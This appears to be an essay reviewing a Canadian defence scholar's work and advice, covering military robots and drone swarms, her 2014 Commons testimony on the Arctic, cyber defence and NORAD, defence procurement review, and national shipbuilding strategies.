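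The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are still in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that they need updating as the Pentagon tries to put AI into more weapons. A month earlier, the president had told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

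### What has happened since 2015

Sloan's chapter is most obviously out of date on combat between robots. She wrote that remote-controlled robots had not yet fought each other, for example in an air battle between armed drones, and that military thinking needed the most work on this subject. Drones have since fought drones over Ukraine, and destroying drones has become a priority elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was trying to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons.

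Her expectation that large numbers would matter again has proved more accurate. She described two ways of fighting with robots. In the "mothership" concept, a few valuable robots carry out a mission and return to a central post. In "swarming", many cheap robots search independently, and when one finds a target it signals the others to converge. She thought swarming would reverse a two-century trend toward smaller, more spread-out armies.

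*How Canada Squandered Its Drone Lead* (Wark, 2025) describes how Ukraine released 117 small armed drones from trucks parked near Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 and attacked the aircraft there. The attack fits Sloan's prediction about numbers and low cost. It is weaker evidence for swarming in her sense, because the Ukrainians knew where the targets were and had driven the drones to them.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 and that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. Sloan had argued that armed forces should develop new doctrine for robots instead of adding them to existing ways of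 fighting, much as Germany combined tanks with aircraft in the Second World War. The plan moves towards this, but a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress.

Fighting on land has been harder to fit into her recommendations. *Autonomous weapons are transforming the battlefield. Ottawa wants to be ready*, an article on Canada's plans, reports that Ukraine has retaken ground with all-robot assaults and posted videos of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground vehicles. When robots meet people in this way, an operator watching through the camera can recognise a surrender and hold fire, but a machine acting alone would have to recognise it without human help.

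International rules have developed slowly. In 2015 Sloan mentioned expert meetings at the United Nations in Geneva, where campaigners wanted a ban. In 2018 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", but governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to keep talking, with no clear objective or timetable, as OpenCanada reported. In July 2025 Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, was still calling for meaningful human control, according to Puddister.

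Sloan's last known public comments on the subject are from March 2016, when Canada's top general asked for armed drones. She told CBC News that it was "high time" Canada bought them (Wright 2016, *Armed drones*). She added that "a human is still in charge and directly tethered to that platform", so she was supporting the remote-controlled weapons she had already recommended. The later publications that Carleton University lists are on other subjects, including hybrid war, communications satellites and shipbuilding. She appears to have made no later public statement on artificial intelligence, and it is not known whether the war in Ukraine has changed her views on lethal autonomous weapons.

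## Advice to Parliament, government and policy institutes

### Testimony on the Arctic and cyber defence

House of Commons committees invite witnesses to testify in public. Each witness gives an opening statement of up to ten minutes, then members question them in turns of five or seven minutes. These limits are strict. When Sloan testified, the chair cut her off just as she began to explain her doubts about the navy's Arctic patrol ships, and she had to finish during another member's turn. The committee can recommend action in a report, but the government does not have to follow it.

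Sloan appears to have testified to a parliamentary committee only once, on 25 March 2014. The Standing Committee on National Defence was returning to a study of the defence of North America and was still deciding what to examine. Sloan named two priorities, the Arctic and cyber defence (*Evidence*, 2014).

Sloan divided the Arctic problem into surveillance, which means knowing what is happening there, and control, which means being able to do something about it. For surveillance, Canada had patrol aircraft, satellites and a chain of radars, but it lacked drones that could watch the water continuously and report almost immediately. DND had started a drone programme at the end of 2005, but Sloan said it had stalled for lack of money. Jack Harris, an opposition member, objected that the American drones she had mentioned were extremely expensive and might not suit the Arctic, and asked whether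 the government should study the options first. Sloan guessed that the department had already done most of that work. Canada ordered 11 MQ-9B drones, descendants of the Predator, in December 2023.

Canada had only diesel submarines to control its Arctic waters, and they are of limited use under ice. But Sloan thought the main danger came from shipping rather than war. She expected ships to start using the shorter Arctic routes once enough ice had melted to make the risk worthwhile, even though the weather would still be treacherous. The likely results were an oil spill, a ship caught in the ice, or smuggling. She therefore called it "critical" to build a new polar icebreaker, which the Mulroney government had first promised in the mid-1980s.

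Her forecast about emergencies has held up well. Two ships have since run aground in the Canadian Arctic, the cruise ship Akademik Ioffe in 2018 and the cargo ship Thamesborg, in the Northwest Passage, in 2025. Canada did not sign construction contracts for its two new polar icebreakers until March 2025.

Sloan was "of mixed mind" about the patrol ships. She would have liked to have them, but with limited money she preferred to arm the coast guard and put military personnel on its vessels. The United States Coast Guard is already armed, and she found the American division of labour easier to understand than Canada's mixture of agencies. Canada still built six patrol ships for the navy and ordered two more for the coast guard. In 2025 the government moved the coast guard into the defence minister's portfolio but kept it civilian. Sloan did not tell the committee how much the training and new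 legal powers needed to arm the coast guard would cost, so it is hard to judge whether her alternative would have saved money.

Her most unusual suggestion was that Canada might buy submarines jointly with Australia. She reasoned that Canada cannot build one force for home and another for abroad, so it should favour equipment that works in both places. Submarines could operate in the Arctic, with some limitations, and protect shipping lanes in the Asia-Pacific. Canada's Victoria class and Australia's Collins class were about the same age, and both needed replacing in the 2020s.

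That opportunity ended in 2021, when Australia chose nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. Canada is buying conventional submarines separately and shortlisted a German and a South Korean builder in 2025. A witness told the Standing Committee on National Defence in 2026 that the new submarines would be in the water years earlier than under the old procurement approach.

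Sloan mostly raised questions about cyber defence. The US military had a Cyber Command with a role in protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. Canada's 2010 strategy gave the lead to Public Safety, a civilian department, and made National Defence responsible for its own networks. Sloan said it was unclear what the military would do if a cyberattack killed people in Canada. She thought a Canadian cyber command probably belonged within National Defence, for consistency with the United States, but admitted she had no good answer yet.

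The chair asked whether offensive cyberwar might produce something like the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. Sloan saw difficulties with this because a country can only deter an attacker it can identify, and because cyber weapons are hard to control. She cited Stuxnet, which spread beyond its targets in Iran.

The Canadian Armed Forces set up a Cyber Command in 2024, which settled where the military's cyber forces belong. Sloan's main concern was when those forces should step in to defend a civilian power grid, and creating the command does not by itself settle that.

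### NORAD and the forecast about Russia

Much of the hearing was about NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. This joint command watches for aircraft and missiles, and since 2006 it has also received information about ships, though it does not send ships to respond.

Sloan thought this might change in the Arctic. If the two countries agreed to patrol northern waters together, someone would have to coordinate the ships, and NORAD was a sensible choice because it already received the surveillance information. A joint planning group had examined the idea in 2006, but the governments decided not to go that far. She expected that Canada, "the overlooked ally", would have to raise the subject.

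She also suggested what each country could offer. By her count, Canada had 18 icebreakers and the United States had two, while the Americans had better surveillance from space. In 2024 Canada, the United States and Finland announced a somewhat similar arrangement, the ICE Pact, but it covers cooperation on building icebreakers, whereas Sloan was mainly thinking of joint patrols. The pact was one of the subjects of a podcast that the Canadian Global Affairs Institute (2025) recorded with a Canadian deputy minister and the head of the shipbuilder Davie.

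Harris doubted that the Americans would share information about their own submarines, because the two countries disagree about the legal status of the Northwest Passage. Sloan replied that melting ice would let Canada's quiet diesel submarines travel further north and find the American ones, which would give Washington a reason to cooperate. When Harris asked whether they could do this throughout the Arctic, she conceded that it depended on how many submarines Canada had, which was four at the time.

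The other witness, Philippe Lagassé, wanted NORAD to cover land, sea and cyber defence as well, and wanted Canada to reconsider its 2005 refusal to join American missile defence. Sloan had opposed that refusal in *Security and Defence in the Terrorist Era*, and at the hearing she said Canada had lost access to American surveillance from space because of it. Lagassé pointed out that Canada still had some involvement in missile defence, since under a 2004 agreement NORAD's missile warnings could support the American system, and Canadians worked beside Americans in operating it.

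Russia had annexed Crimea a week earlier, and several members asked what this meant for the north. Sloan had seen two interpretations of Russia's behaviour. One was that Russia would militarise the Arctic, and the other was that it would settle its claims under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. She leaned toward the second.

Russia has continued to pursue its seabed claims through the UN process, as Sloan expected, but it has also expanded its Arctic bases. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other Arctic states suspended much of their cooperation with it, and Canada announced a large programme to modernise NORAD. Sloan was too optimistic about what Russia's use of the legal process implied for security.

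She was more definite about China and Russia, which she saw as "individual threats but not as a combined threat". She acknowledged that they held joint exercises but expected each to pursue its own interests in the Arctic. In July 2024 Russian and Chinese bombers flew together near Alaska, and NORAD fighters intercepted them. This was more cooperation in the region than Sloan had led the committee to expect, though one joint flight does not amount to an alliance.

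### The review panel

One member asked what Canada's next fighter aircraft should be able to do. Sloan answered that it had to fight other aircraft and strike ground targets, because Canada needed one aircraft for operations at home and abroad. Lagassé declined to answer because he was an independent reviewer of the options, and the reviewers had agreed not to comment before a public report came out.

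Sloan later accepted a similar restriction. In November 2022 she joined the Independent Review Panel for Defence Acquisition, according to its *Progress Report 2021-2022*. Lagassé left the panel the same year.

The government created the panel in 2015, when critics thought the military was justifying its requirements poorly and making them so complicated that they slowed approval. Requirements matter because they determine what Canada can buy. If the air force asks for a range that only one aircraft can achieve, for example, it has effectively chosen the aircraft before any competition begins.

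The panel reviews every defence equipment or infrastructure project worth more than 100 million Canadian dollars, and the minister or deputy minister can refer smaller ones. It normally examines each project twice:

- **Before the options analysis.** The panel asks what the armed forces cannot do at present, whether government policy supports filling that gap, and whether the project's main requirements describe the need properly. It sends its comments to the vice chief of the defence staff and the project team, who can still correct problems cheaply.
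- **After the options analysis.** By this time officials have compared the possible solutions and written a business case. The panel checks that the detailed requirements match the main ones and that there is a strong rationale for the recommended option. It then advises the defence minister.

Both reviews take place before the department asks for approval to spend large sums. The panel does not choose suppliers, and the minister can reject its advice.

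That advice is a Cabinet confidence, which the government keeps secret to protect ministers' private deliberations. Outsiders cannot tell what Sloan recommended on any project, or whether she disagreed with her colleagues. She was the only career academic among the members listed in early 2023. The others had backgrounds in the navy, aerospace and senior government management, according to the Government of Canada.

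The published reports describe the panel's work only in general terms. In 2021 and 2022 the panel reviewed 28 projects worth more than 20 billion Canadian dollars and sent the minister 13 letters of advice. Thirteen projects had no approved funding yet or were expected to run short of money. Sloan was a member for only the last two months of that period, so most of this work was done before she joined. But the panel finished the report in 2023, so she may have helped with its broader observations.

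Those observations were mostly about delay. Senior officials said projects lacked speed, staff and agility. The panel found growing interest in new ways of buying equipment, but said the efforts remained "largely conceptual". It suggested speeding up projects for which only one solution was feasible, and asked project teams to state more clearly the minimum number of vehicles or aircraft they needed. This would make it easier to decide what to give up when costs rose.

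It is unclear whether Sloan is still on the panel in December 2026. Members serve three or four years, so a term that began in November 2022 would have ended by November 2026 unless the government extended it. The official page that lists her as a member dates from January 2023.

The system around the panel has changed considerably since she joined. In October 2025 ministers told the Standing Committee on National Defence (2025) about the new Defence Investment Agency and its chief executive, Doug Guzman. The agency aims to bring decisions that several departments used to share into one structure, and to work on projects from the planning stage.

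On 6 October 2026 the government introduced Bill C-40, which would turn the Defence Investment Agency into a Crown corporation (a state-owned company). The agency would have its own board but answer to a minister, Boucher (2026) explained in *New Defence Investment Agency Crown corporation to speed up buying*. The bill is meant to speed up military procurement, Nichols (2026) reported in *Feds table bill to turn Defence Investment Agency into Crown corporation*.

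Lagassé analysed the bill the same day in *Defence Investment Incorporated* (Lagassé, 2026). He called it an improvement on a version from the spring, partly because the new procurement minister would belong to the defence portfolio instead of running a separate department. That minister could also give the corporation binding orders.

None of this necessarily affects the Independent Review Panel for Defence Acquisition, which challenges the military's account of what it needs. The agency is mainly concerned with how Canada buys equipment. But it now gets involved at about the stage when the panel does its reviews, and a government trying to save time may look for steps to combine or remove. It is not yet clear whether the agency has changed the panel's role.

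### Policy institutes and a military college

Sloan's earlier advisory work included a commission on the Royal Military College's governance. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set it up in September 2012 after the military colleges' faculty association complained about how the colleges were run. Sloan, Boadway and Nash (2013) published its findings in *Report of the Commission on Governance of the Royal Military College*.

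The commissioners were concerned that the college lacked due process in filling academic posts, did not control promotions, and had no tenure, the job security that protects professors who hold unpopular views. They recommended hiring, promotion and tenure procedures like those of other Canadian universities, according to CAUT's *Commission calls for change to governance of military college*. One would expect CAUT, a professors' association, to welcome this, though one of the three commissioners was a retired infantry officer.

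Sloan's main link to a policy institute has been her fellowship at the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, the only such fellowship that her published biographies confirm. She was a fellow by July 2018 and still one in June 2020, but the institute gives no start or end date. Fellows write papers and appear on the institute's podcasts, which helps academics reach officials and journalists who may not read scholarly journals.

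The Canadian Global Affairs Institute (2018) interviewed Sloan for a podcast in July 2018, just before a NATO summit. Topics included Canada's future in NATO, the alliance's new command structure, and Donald Trump's pressure on members to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. The institute also linked to her article in The Hill Times, an Ottawa political newspaper, on whether Canada could carry out several military operations at once, as its 2017 defence policy had promised.

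Her CDFAI page lists two pieces, a commentary called "Defending Canada from bots, trolls, and terrorists" and a longer paper on procurement. She wrote the paper with eight other people, including David Perry, who had earned his doctorate at Carleton. In June 2020, the Canadian Global Affairs Institute (2020) described it as recent and named the Canadian Defence and Security Network as co-publisher. William Richardson, then a recent master's graduate, is listed first and the other authors follow alphabetically, so Sloan's place near the end doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

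In *Toward Agile Procurement for National Defence*, Richardson, Bennett, Dempster and colleagues (2020) argued that Canada buys equipment too slowly to keep up with software and other fast-changing technology. They blamed distrust between ministers, departments and the central agencies that control spending. After each failed purchase, the government added another committee, review or audit, which may have reduced risk but together made the system rigid.

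The authors proposed giving DND and the armed forces more freedom to experiment. Long-running "evergreen" projects could fund continual improvements, with managers free to move money between their parts. A new kind of funding could combine the flexibility of an operating budget with the larger sums available for capital purchases. Technical upgrades, such as new software for a radio every year, could also skip some of the approval stages required for a new warship.

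In return, the department would have to be open about its mistakes and what it had learned from them. This is the hardest part of the proposal because ministers would take on the political risk immediately, while the benefits might not appear for years, and an opposition party could use every admission against them. The authors accepted that their suggestion might seem "fanciful at best", but thought the existing system was unsustainable.

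Sloan had put her name to the paper, which listed "independent reviews" among the layers that made procurement rigid. Two years later, she joined an independent review panel. The two positions are compatible if early scrutiny prevents longer delays later, as the panel believes it does. Most officials who answered its 2023 survey said the panel had improved their projects, but fewer responded than in earlier years, and officials may be reluctant to criticise a body that advises their minister.

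DND has since launched a pilot of "continuous capability sustainment", which upgrades equipment in regular small steps, and the next stage is to extend it to other platforms, according to the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of Capability Acquisition Modernization*. The approach closely resembles the paper's evergreen projects, but this does not prove that the paper influenced the department.

The government has since created a single defence procurement agency, against the authors' advice. They wrote that exchanging trust for transparency would do "far more to improve defence procurement than a single agency will". It is too early to say who was right. The CDA Institute's *The Next Challenge in Defence Procurement Reform* credits the government with remarkable progress but says that the agency does not fundamentally solve the problem of several ministers sharing responsibility. The Office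 of the Procurement Ombud's *Turning Complexity into Capability* likewise lists fragmented accountability, delays and rising costs among the system's persistent problems.

### Shipbuilding in three countries

In 2014, Sloan told the defence committee that shipbuilding was "absolutely the priority that must go forward". She said that Canada had bought none of the new equipment promised in its 2008 defence strategy, and that the department had struggled to manage projects since budget cuts in 1995. She returned to procurement in a March 2025 article, which Carleton University lists as "National Shipbuilding Strategies in Australia, Britain, and Canada".

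A national shipbuilding strategy is meant to end a cycle of boom and bust. When a government orders a whole fleet at once and then nothing for 20 years, shipyards hire thousands of people, later lose them, and have to start the next fleet with an inexperienced workforce. Steady orders help the yards keep skilled workers. But the navy must then keep buying from the same few yards, even if a foreign builder could deliver sooner or for less.

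Australia, Britain and Canada are good countries to compare because all three are building frigates based on the British Type 26. Australia and Canada selected the design in 2018. Britain planned to build eight, Australia nine and Canada 15, but Australia cut its order to six in 2024. The shared design makes it easier to see how much of the cost and delay comes from the way each country organises the work, although each navy has made its own changes to the design.

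Relying on a few yards has also meant that Canada must delay one ship to build another. In 2014 Sloan supported building the navy's supply ship first in Vancouver, even though this pushed back the polar icebreaker, which she had just told the committee was critical. Canada is making an exception for its new submarines, since both shortlisted builders proposed to build them abroad.
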